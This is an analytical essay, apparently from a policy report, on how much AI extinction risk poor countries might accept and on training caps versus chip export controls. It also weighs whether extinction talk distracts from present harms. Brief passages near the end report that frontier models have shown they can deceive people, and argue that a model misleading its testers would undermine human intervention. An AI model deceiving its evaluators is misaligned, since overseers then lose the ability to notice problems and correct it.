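When γ = 2, the value of a year of life relative to consumption falls so steeply as consumption falls that the model stops making sense. Below about 29% of American consumption, a year of life is worth less than the consumption in it. Jones notes that this cannot be right, since a year of life includes that consumption and so must be worth at least as much. Below 14%, life has a negative value. Most of the countries for which the question matters are in or near this range, so the γ = 2 results are of very little use for them unless someone recalibrates the model.

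Every figure in the table is extrapolated to lower incomes from what Americans will pay to avoid dying, and a different calibration could change the answer completely. If people in a poor country also valued a year of life at six times their own, much smaller, annual consumption, v would be 6 there too, and the country would want the stricter limit with any share below 100%. Research on what people in poor countries actually give up to reduce their risk of death would probably do more to answer the question than another model of superintelligence.

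The model also leaves out growth that would happen anyway. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added 2% annual growth without AI. In most cases the results changed modestly, but in one version the time people should run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another they should never start it. The change would matter more for a poor country that is already growing quickly. If its economy would grow by 5% a year without AI and 10% with it, AI adds only five percentage points, and the 2.70% limit falls to 1.35% or lower. A stagnating country has more reason to accept the risk because it would grow little without AI.

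### Longer lives as well as richer ones

Jones also considers an AI that improves medicine as well as raising incomes, using a second model in which people face a one-off extinction risk. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, they should accept up to 29%. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but years of life are in the same units as the risk, because this accounting treats death from cancer and death from AI as about equally bad for the person who dies.

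Medical advances from AI could loosen poor countries' limits considerably, because these countries have many early deaths to prevent. In Jones's simpler model, a fall in ordinary mortality offsets extinction risk one for one. If AI cut the yearly risk of death by half a percentage point, the limit for the country with half the growth benefits would rise from 1.35% to 1.85%, above the American 1.67%. But if the same medicines cut American mortality by as much, the American limit would rise to 2.17%, and the poorer country would again have the lower limit.

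The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the medical argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 minus 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

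These cut-offs compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer, waiting is often better. In a version with discounting and diminishing returns to longer life, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, an initial risk of 20% justifies a delay of about one year, and an initial risk of 50% justifies a delay of more than eight years.

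Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right. The old and sick also may not live to see a safer attempt. In an invented example, a successful launch would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 60. A person whose life is now half as good as it would be afterwards would gain from launching at any risk up to 67%. If their life is now only a quarter as good, they would gain at any risk up to 83%. Anyone who gives extra moral weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch than someone who weights everyone equally.

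Bostrom finds that the youth of poor countries' populations only partly offsets this, even though young people can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, because poor countries have a larger share of young people, but people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

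Bostrom warns that what people say they want may differ from what would serve them best on his measure, and he does not claim that poor people would ask for an earlier launch. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, care about grandchildren or later generations, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer they think others approve of. He also leaves aside whether citizens of the leading countries would gain more than everyone else. His argument gives a reason for v to be low in poor countries but does not address s, so it cannot by itself show that these countries should want laxer limits.

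### People who do not exist yet

Most of Bostrom's critics object to which people he counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) criticizes the analysis for omitting future generations, whom many living people care about a great deal. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. This raised the best delay in Bostrom's simplest timing model from 8 months to 11 years, given a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. It would not be a great sacrifice, because people would still expect to live for another 1,008 years.

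Concern for humanity's survival lowers the risk that both rich and poor countries would accept. It also narrows the gap between them because, in this model, poverty reduces the value people place on their own lives but gives them no reason to value humanity's survival less. If people in both countries in the benefit-share calculation value humanity's survival as much as an average American values their own life, v rises by 6 in each. (This ignores that descendants would also be richer.) The American limit then falls to 0.83%. The country at a tenth of American consumption would accept 1.03% with full benefits and 0.52% with half, and its break-even share rises from 62% to 81%.

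When Jones discounts the future less, however, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with γ = 2 or 3, because every later generation lives longer too. Few people would accept that conclusion. It probably comes from the assumption that a tenth of humanity dying is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying, and Jones concedes that many people feel otherwise.

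### Whether the gains would arrive

A government deciding how much risk to accept does not know in advance what share of the benefit it will get. If it thinks it is equally likely to get the full benefit or nothing, it should act roughly as if its share were half. For the country at a tenth of American consumption, that alone is enough to move it from the laxer limit to the stricter one.

The share could even be negative. Abungu and colleagues warn that highly capable AI could leave people in the Global South worse off economically. There would then be no growth to weigh against the danger, and the acceptable risk would be zero unless AI improved their lives in some other way. Access to the technology would not guarantee a gain either. In Southeast Asia, infrastructure and skills will help determine who benefits, who bears the risks and who has the power to shape how people use AI, according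 to the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*.

The same doubt applies to the medical gains. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper asked why everyone should expect to live longer, when elites might keep the treatments for themselves or governments might withhold them from other nations. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

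Doubt about whether they will share in the gains from AI seems the best reason to expect poor countries to want strict limits despite their poverty. It is also the easiest reason to remove, since a credible promise of access or money would raise the share a government expects and make it more tolerant of risk.

### Governments and the people they govern

Jones and Bostrom both describe what would be best for people, not what governments would choose. Bostrom's critics on LessWrong pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified by the prospect of universal infertility, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, run up debts for later generations to pay, and care relatively little about foreigners. Both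 points seem right, since a government can give little weight to future citizens' pensions and still regard the end of the country as unthinkable.

A national average also hides who would gain. With log utility, a consultant in a poor country who consumes half as much as the average American and gets the full benefit of AI would accept a risk of 1.9% a year. A farmer in the same country who consumes a fiftieth as much and gets a tenth of the benefit would accept only 0.5%. These consumption and benefit shares are invented, but AI's gains in developing countries do seem to go mostly to professionals, who also have influence with ministers.

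Leaders also have their own interests. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), people who value only their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. An ageing president who hopes for a cure, or who needs growth before the next election, has reasons to hurry that the country does not share.

Officials could also be too cautious. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause may never end if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, because each successive group may prefer to wait. He thinks this is more likely under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. By his reasoning, healthy and well-paid diplomats might set stricter limits than their countries' poorest citizens would choose.

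Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, most of whom live outside the United States and China. Such a rule could delay a launch but not speed one up, so it would tighten the limits even if poor people turned out to be fairly tolerant of risk. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can work out how a choice would affect people regardless of who makes it.

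A country can also accept risk for the sake of growth and still place a high value on avoiding it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that an average American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's income per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. The same reasoning, with v at 3.7 and 40 years of life left, gives about $6,000 for someone who consumes $4,000 a year, or a year and a half of their consumption. Even a country that would accept more danger than the United States in return for fast growth should therefore support precautions that slow its growth only slightly, such as a few weeks of outside testing before a release.

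## Limits on building AI and limits on spreading it

How much a precaution burdens a poorer country depends largely on whether it limits the development of AI or its spread. Limits on development, such as a cap on training runs, first affect the few companies able to exceed them, along with their shareholders and suppliers. Limits on spread, such as export controls on chips, bans on publishing a model's weights and restrictions on access to particular models (which the US government has also used), mainly affect people who would have used the technology, most of whom live in countries with no frontier developer.

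If governments followed these interests, non-frontier states would press for tighter limits on development and looser ones on diffusion.

### A cap on training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, is an example of a severe limit on building AI. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

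Member states would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Members would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the figure in China's advanced tier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation this limit would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computation.

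People could keep using existing AI models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, from the cap. Work on drug discovery or climate modelling would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. A school in Malawi that uses a chatbot today could keep using it, and would miss out only on the better one that the companies would have built next.

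The United States and China would bear most of the direct burden, since they would stop their own developers and pay for the treaty's regular budget. They would also hold nearly all the power. An Executive Council, at first made up of these two countries, would set policy by consensus. Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, on site and in writing, every member's training runs above 10²² FLOP. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized language model in Portuguese, for example, would need two foreign signatures. The draft therefore combines a very strict limit with very little international participation.

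Members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues leave open the possibility of ending that access too.

### Controls on chips and published weights

The American chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a limit on spreading AI. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sellers anywhere also need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms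 embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

US limits on chip exports are hurting Malaysia, among other countries. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Three days before Washington filed its chip export rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. A smuggling investigation had also unsettled the industry, so the expected controls may explain only part of the stalling. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for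 American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that controls like these are based on the wrong measure. The US government has used the computing power behind a model to judge how dangerous it is, but small systems can be dangerous too. Ukraine's army uses models roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as one of Nvidia's advanced chips. Chinese companies have also trained leading models on chips that complied with the export rules.

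They write that the result for the Global South is "enforced technological underdevelopment". Countries that cannot build their own systems have to rent software and computing power from the North. The controls also don't stop companies from exporting surveillance tools to African, Southeast Asian and Latin American governments, because such tools need little computing power.

The objection that compute-based rules hold back development applies to some rules more than others. A reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would not burden a Kenyan start-up, because it will never train a model that large, but a quota on chips could limit it severely. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed such quotas on many countries, though the government announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. Gupta and Reddie do not measure how much development such controls prevent.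 The IMF simulation of export restrictions suggests that the loss could be large, though chips alone would do little for countries that also lack electricity and trained people.

People also disagree about whether export controls make anyone safer. Chips are easy to count and few companies make them, so controls can slow developers that American regulators cannot reach. Amodei would keep the controls to stop authoritarian states from getting ahead while democracies slow down. But controls do not slow the leading developers. In December 2025, the US government also approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie take this as evidence that the government never settled what harm the controls were meant to prevent.

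The dispute over open weights is harder to resolve because both sides are right about the basic facts. A government that runs a published model on its own machines can adapt it to local languages, and no foreign company can switch it off. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, has called for open-source AI. But publication can't be undone, even if it proves to be a mistake. Serving a dangerous model through the developer's computers would preserve most of its uses and some of its safeguards, but governments would lose the independence that made open weights attractive.

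### The prediction in numbers

In Jones's model, a limit is worth having if the value of the added safety (v times the fall in annual risk) exceeds the growth lost. As an invented example, suppose that unrestricted AI brings annual growth of 10% to the average American, 5% to a country with a tenth of American consumption and 30% to a shareholder in a frontier company, and that it carries a 2% annual risk of killing everyone. A cap on training halves everyone's growth and cuts the risk to 0.5%. A chip embargo cuts the poorer country's growth to 1%, leaves the other two growth rates unchanged and cuts the risk only to 1.8%. The table shows both sides of the comparison in percentage points of growth a year.

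| | Cap: growth lost | Cap: value of safety | Embargo: growth lost | Embargo: value of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 5.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Poorer country | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Shareholder | 15.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 1.7 |

The poorer country would support the cap and oppose the embargo, while the shareholder would do the opposite. The average American would support both.

The prediction that non-frontier states oppose chip controls is more reliable than the prediction that they support the cap. A government can see a cancelled data centre whatever it believes about extinction, but its support for the cap depends on that belief. To make up for the lost growth, the cap would have to reduce the poorer country's annual risk by about 0.7 percentage points. A government that put the whole risk at 0.1% would reject both limits.

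### Cases that strain the prediction

**Delayed medicines.** In this model, a fall in ordinary mortality counts the same as an equal fall in catastrophic risk. The cap in the example cuts catastrophic risk by 1.5 percentage points, about 0.8 more than the country needs to make up for lost growth. The cap would leave the country worse off only if the delayed medicines would have lowered its annual death rate by more than 0.8 points, which is most of a typical death rate of 1%. But if the cap cut the risk by only 0.75 points, delaying medicines that would have saved 8 people in every 10,000 each year would be enough to leave the country worse off.

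The draft treaty's medical exemptions would reduce this loss but might not eliminate it, since a narrow tool for designing molecules may be a poor substitute for a general model that can also read the literature and plan experiments. The United States or China could also veto an exemption. A Nigerian health minister might reasonably support the cap and still demand a say in what it exempts.

A poor state has good reason to want a strict limit on spreading an open model that helps build a pathogen, because the pathogen could reach that state even if nobody there had downloaded the model. Its government can support open models in general and still want this one withheld.

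Gupta and Reddie's own proposal would allow for that. They would count any system able to design new pathogens as a weapon, whatever its developer intended, and would test for the ability directly instead of inferring it from computing power. The test would have to come before publication. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. Their 10²³ FLOP limit on further training would also still allow the small adjustments that remove a model's safeguards.

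Suppose a ban on making AI models freely available would lower growth by 0.1 percentage points in a poor country of 50 million people. At a v of 3.7, the ban would be worth it if it prevented about 13,500 deaths a year. Few cyberattacks using such a model would kill that many people, but one that shut down the payment system could easily cost more than 0.1% of output, so the government might prefer the ban on economic grounds alone.

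A chip embargo against that government would not protect it, because the attacker is probably in another country. It needs everyone to lose access to the dangerous model while it remains free to buy chips. The prediction should therefore distinguish between two kinds of diffusion-side limits. Non-frontier states have most reason to resist limits that restrict buyers by country, and some reason to accept limits that restrict systems by hazard. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, makes a similar distinction in export control. The international control regimes apply the same rules to every country for shared security reasons, and SIPRI warns that controls which target particular states or serve purely strategic interests could undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general.

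States that hope to reach the frontier, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, might oppose both kinds of limit. A chip embargo would stop them from catching up, and a training cap would make catching up less rewarding. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the draft treaty's cap, and their owners could keep using them, but latecomers could never train models equal to them. India objected to a similar division between nuclear haves and have-nots, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

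Still, a cap would hold the leaders back while others caught up. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. About 390 of them, costing about $12 million, could do it in a month. A government that mainly wants to avoid depending on other countries might welcome a cap that made the best new model cost so little to train, but a government that wants to lead would not. The draft leaves room to add powerful states to the Executive Council, and India would probably ask for a seat before it signed.

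### Why a training cap needs control of chips everywhere

The cap is also hard to enforce because reaching it takes so few chips. If a few hundred chips can reach it in a month, a few thousand can go well past it, so inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires members to register and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days. The American rule's threshold for serving Chinese customers is equivalent to about 760 H100s, enough to reach the draft's cap in about two weeks. A treaty that limited only development would therefore require much closer control of chips than the rule Malaysia objects to.

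If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, the threshold for monitoring clusters would have to tighten from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because governments would otherwise eventually have to monitor home computers.

Countries outside the treaty create a separate problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when a member should be allowed to leave, using the representative case of a non-member that acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. He recommends only four months' notice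 for withdrawal, because developers have built a frontier data centre that quickly. Few members would trust the cap for long if they expected to need that exit, so they have a strong motive to keep chips away from non-members.

Even a plan written for countries outside the AI race includes such controls. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that most countries unable to compete would gain from preventing superintelligence, and proposes a coalition that would take effect once its members had 20% of world output and population. The coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Poor states that did not join could therefore lose access to AI, although the treaty is meant to protect them too.

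Export controls can also limit development. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the November rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. In effect, the rule caps development for only one side of the race.

Delay would further blur the distinction between limits on building AI and limits on spreading it. The draft could leave existing models in use because the models of mid-2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If governments waited until models could do AI research unaided, they would have to restrict how people used those models as well as how companies trained new ones, and more of the burden would fall on ordinary users everywhere.

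A non-frontier state would therefore rarely get to vote for a training cap without chip controls, but those controls could take very different forms. The November rule treats a Malaysian buyer differently from an American one in the same city, and Malaysia can do nothing to qualify for the exemption. Under the draft treaty, Malaysia could get chips by joining and accepting inspection, which is a much better offer for a country that wants both safety and data centres.

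This approach has drawbacks, though. Inspectors might use chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely. The Council could also limit how many new chips factories made, which would favour the countries that already own most of the existing chips. A member that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and members could use force as a last resort against a dangerous project in any country, even one that had not signed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats states' willingness to accept the necessary monitoring as a key uncertainty, and notes that proposals for international control of AI face some of the obstacles that long held up similar plans for atomic energy.

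Some governments could not comply without help. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US government for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips because his officials lacked the records to enforce the American rule, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Technology could provide some of that help. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the US senator Tom Cotton (2025) proposed testing anti-smuggling software on chips sent to Malaysia and pointed to features that verify a chip's location. The same features could help inspectors enforce a training cap, but a government that accepted them would have to trust whoever received the data.

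## The argument that extinction risk distracts from present harms

The calculations so far treat catastrophic risk as a cost that a government weighs against growth. Several writers on AI and the Global South object to starting there. In their view, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing to people in poorer countries. A critic who says this may be making any of four claims:

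- AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.
- The risk is real, but present harms are more urgent.
- Talk of extinction serves large AI companies.
- The usual picture of catastrophe ignores how vulnerability differs between countries.

Many critics make more than one of these claims, but only the claim that extinction is improbable is a reason to accept a looser catastrophic threshold.

### Who holds which claim

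Authors who write from or about the Global South put most weight on vulnerability. Singh and Vale wrote the essay *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. They object that scholars usually imagine existential risk as a single blow from something like an asteroid or a superintelligent machine, when a society's survival also depends on how exposed and fragile it is. They argue that AI already threatens people in the South on an equivalent scale, and point to autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots replacing call-centre workers in the Philippines, and electronic waste from richer countries. Their point about vulnerability doesn't depend on that equivalence, which is hard to accept because the Philippines would survive the loss of its call centres, even though many families would be impoverished.

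Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, makes the same point more moderately. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, calls the dangers of frontier models legitimate concerns, but argues that a model can pass every test for bioweapons and deception and still hurt people where courts are weak, records are poor and nobody tested it in the local language. The UN's scientific panel, for example, reported that AI systems had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". *Whose Safety?* (2026) similarly reports finding no attempt in the AI safety literature to address harm to Black people.

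Most people use "distraction" to mean the claim about urgency. The economist Naudé (2022) warns in *Longtermism*, an opinion article in a South African newspaper, that concern for the far future could divert money from development aid. Naudé cites a 1995 growth model in which existential risk is a preoccupation of rich countries. That fits Jones's finding that poorer people would accept more risk for growth. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) also argue in *AI and the falling sky* that headlines about extinction divert attention from fairness, but they want a "wide-angle lens" that takes both seriously.

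Jecker and colleagues add that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about AI ethics, because their companies profit from AI. Naudé goes further and says that longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a moral priority, serves the ambitions of billionaires. In the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a Tsinghua University scholar observes that the American emphasis on existential risk makes US companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The scholar thinks Europe and China also define risk in ways that suit them.

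Hardly any of these authors says that extinction is too unlikely to matter. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, write that people should not dismiss existential risks entirely, and that the focus on immediate harms is just as rooted in Western concerns. They want the UN to weigh each fear by its probability and consequences, whoever holds it. The argument that extinction is improbable comes mainly from researchers in rich countries. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would face many physical limits. For example, it would need people to supply its energy and chips until machines ran the whole economy, and people would have many chances to intervene before then.

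Most of the scholars and advocates who make the distraction argument on behalf of the Global South are not asking for looser limits on frontier AI. But they are only a handful of people, and governments may think differently.

### The argument, premise by premise

The strongest version combines urgency with vulnerability:

1. Attention, money and regulatory staff are scarce.
2. Concern about extinction directs them towards hypothetical harms.
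3. Whatever goes to hypothetical harms is lost to present ones.
4. The people who suffer present harms, many of them in the Global South, therefore get less protection.

Work on AI oversight and safety is scarce in poorer countries. In late 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

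The second premise is less secure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. It finds little evidence for any of them. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and tobacco and energy executives gained influence while playing down the dangers of their products. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper is not neutral.

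Swoboda and colleagues saw limited evidence that companies consistently frame public debate around future risks. That finding is also out of date, because Amodei framed the debate that way in his essays of autumn 2026. Whether the essays drew attention away from present harms depends on the third premise, that the total amount of attention is fixed.

### Experiments on competition for attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the premise on individuals. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

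Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. The first group's were about existential risks, the second's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

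The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
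| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

Only the 0.42-point fall in the May study looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051), and the larger June study did not reproduce it. A calculation from the June P-value suggests that the true effect could plausibly be a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not much more. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

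This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about governments. Someone filling in a survey can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a ministry with one AI specialist has to choose which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The experiments also covered only the United States and Britain, and measured the effect of a few headlines, not of years of coverage.

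### Whether institutions have a fixed budget of attention

California's record suggests that a legislature can address both present harms and catastrophic risk. In 2024 its governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The state adopted a catastrophic-risk law the next year. But California has far more staff than most national governments, which makes it easier to work on both.

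International meetings are a better test of this argument. According to the AI Now Institute, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit put existential risk first and provoked a heated debate about existing harms. If extinction risk had been crowding out those harms, they should have had more room when later summits moved away from safety. But the 2025 Paris summit emphasised innovation and large funding commitments, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). In Africa, too, present harms probably compete for attention mainly with growth, since *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that development dominates AI policy there and that any safety concerns are mostly about the near term.

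Extinction risk may not hold public attention well. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about closer harms such as lost jobs.

The premise is most plausible for specialist staff. Government AI safety institutes concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomy, as Orembo observes, and few countries in the Global South belong to their network. A tester who spends a month on questions about viruses can't spend it checking medical translations into Luo. But most of these institutes exist because of the Bletchley summit, so the testers' jobs, as well as their focus, came from concern about frontier AI. A government could also use the same skills and laboratories for both kinds of test.

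### Why someone worried about present harms might still want strict limits

Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, argues that governments can and should address both kinds of risk, through the UN and the Non-Aligned Movement. Segun and colleagues take a similar position, though they start from present harms. They fear that a technical idea of safety will overlook social and economic harm, but they also want an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system and tests in more than 25 African languages. The two priorities can still conflict, because someone has to decide what a new institute tests first.

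A second reply is that present harms can make later catastrophes worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes this case in general terms. An example from Segun and colleagues shows how this could happen. During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, manipulated public opinion led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. If AI-generated disinformation had the same effect during an engineered pandemic, the virus would spread further. A government that protected public trust now would therefore reduce a catastrophic risk, even if it never mentioned extinction.

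Wiaterek and colleagues address a different worry, that safety slows adoption. They argue that people adopted M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, partly because its security reassured them. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a warning about ignoring local risks. Both examples support making everyday products safe, but they are weak evidence that a strict limit on frontier models would help Kenya adopt AI. M-PESA's customers wanted protection for their money and had no reason to think about catastrophe.

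The third example, a ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022, is more relevant. It hit over 20 government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost about 2.4% of a year's output. The attackers didn't need a frontier model. If AI makes attacks like this easier, a stricter threshold for hacking ability would protect the digital services that a developing country wants to build.

### Cyberattacks, loss of control and the claim of improbability

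The line between present and hypothetical harms has moved since Noema published its essay. By September 2025, according to Wiaterek and colleagues, Google's Gemini models had shown they could help with cyberattacks or lead them. At the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, scientists warned that frontier models had shown they could deceive people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). No single fear dominated, and the list includes both dangers that critics would call hypothetical and ones they would call present.

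Cyberattacks make serious catastrophes more likely but have little bearing on extinction risk, because a country can lose its power grid for weeks and recover. Evidence of deception bears more directly on Noema's argument, because the chances to intervene are useful only if people notice that something is wrong, and a model that misleads its testers makes that harder. Such a model would still depend on people for electricity and chips. It therefore seems reasonable to put the probability of extinction higher than a sceptic would have in 2023, while attributing most of the increase in risk to smaller disasters.

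For thresholds, the smaller disasters may matter more. Companies' rules on biological weapons and hacking would make sense even if extinction were impossible.

### What each claim implies for thresholds

A government that rejects extinction risk altogether has good reason to oppose the most expensive limits. The training cap in the earlier invented example was worth its cost only if it cut the poorer country's yearly risk of death by about 0.7 percentage points, which would prevent about 340,000 deaths a year in a country of 50 million. Few people would expect the cap to save that many lives unless they counted the risk of extinction.

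Limits that barely slow growth are still worth keeping for people who don't believe AI will cause extinction. Suppose that a few weeks of testing before each release lowers growth by 0.01 percentage points. The tests would be worth it if they prevented about 1,350 deaths a year, the equivalent of preventing one pandemic every 370 years that kills 1% of the population. Disbelief in extinction is therefore a strong reason to loosen a training cap but gives almost no reason to loosen a testing rule.

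Believing that present harms are more urgent implies nothing about where the catastrophic threshold should be. A government with this belief might leave the question to others. It could also support a strict limit and keep its specialists working on present harms, because voting takes little staff time, even if checking compliance takes a lot. But its indifference could still loosen the outcome if it traded a strict threshold for something it cared about more.

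Distrust of AI companies is a reason to use binding law and outside testing instead of letting the companies control thresholds. It supports looser limits only if companies designed the limits to keep out competitors. That is more plausible for a ban on open models, which small firms use, than for a rule that applies only to the largest training runs.

Taking vulnerability seriously would widen what the limits cover and might also tighten them. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading companies define severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion is about 6% of Britain's annual output and about 150% of Kenya's. The paper proposes counting economic damage as severe when it reaches 5% of a country's output. For Britain that is about $180 billion, so little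 would change. For Kenya it is about $6.5 billion, roughly a thirtieth of $200 billion.

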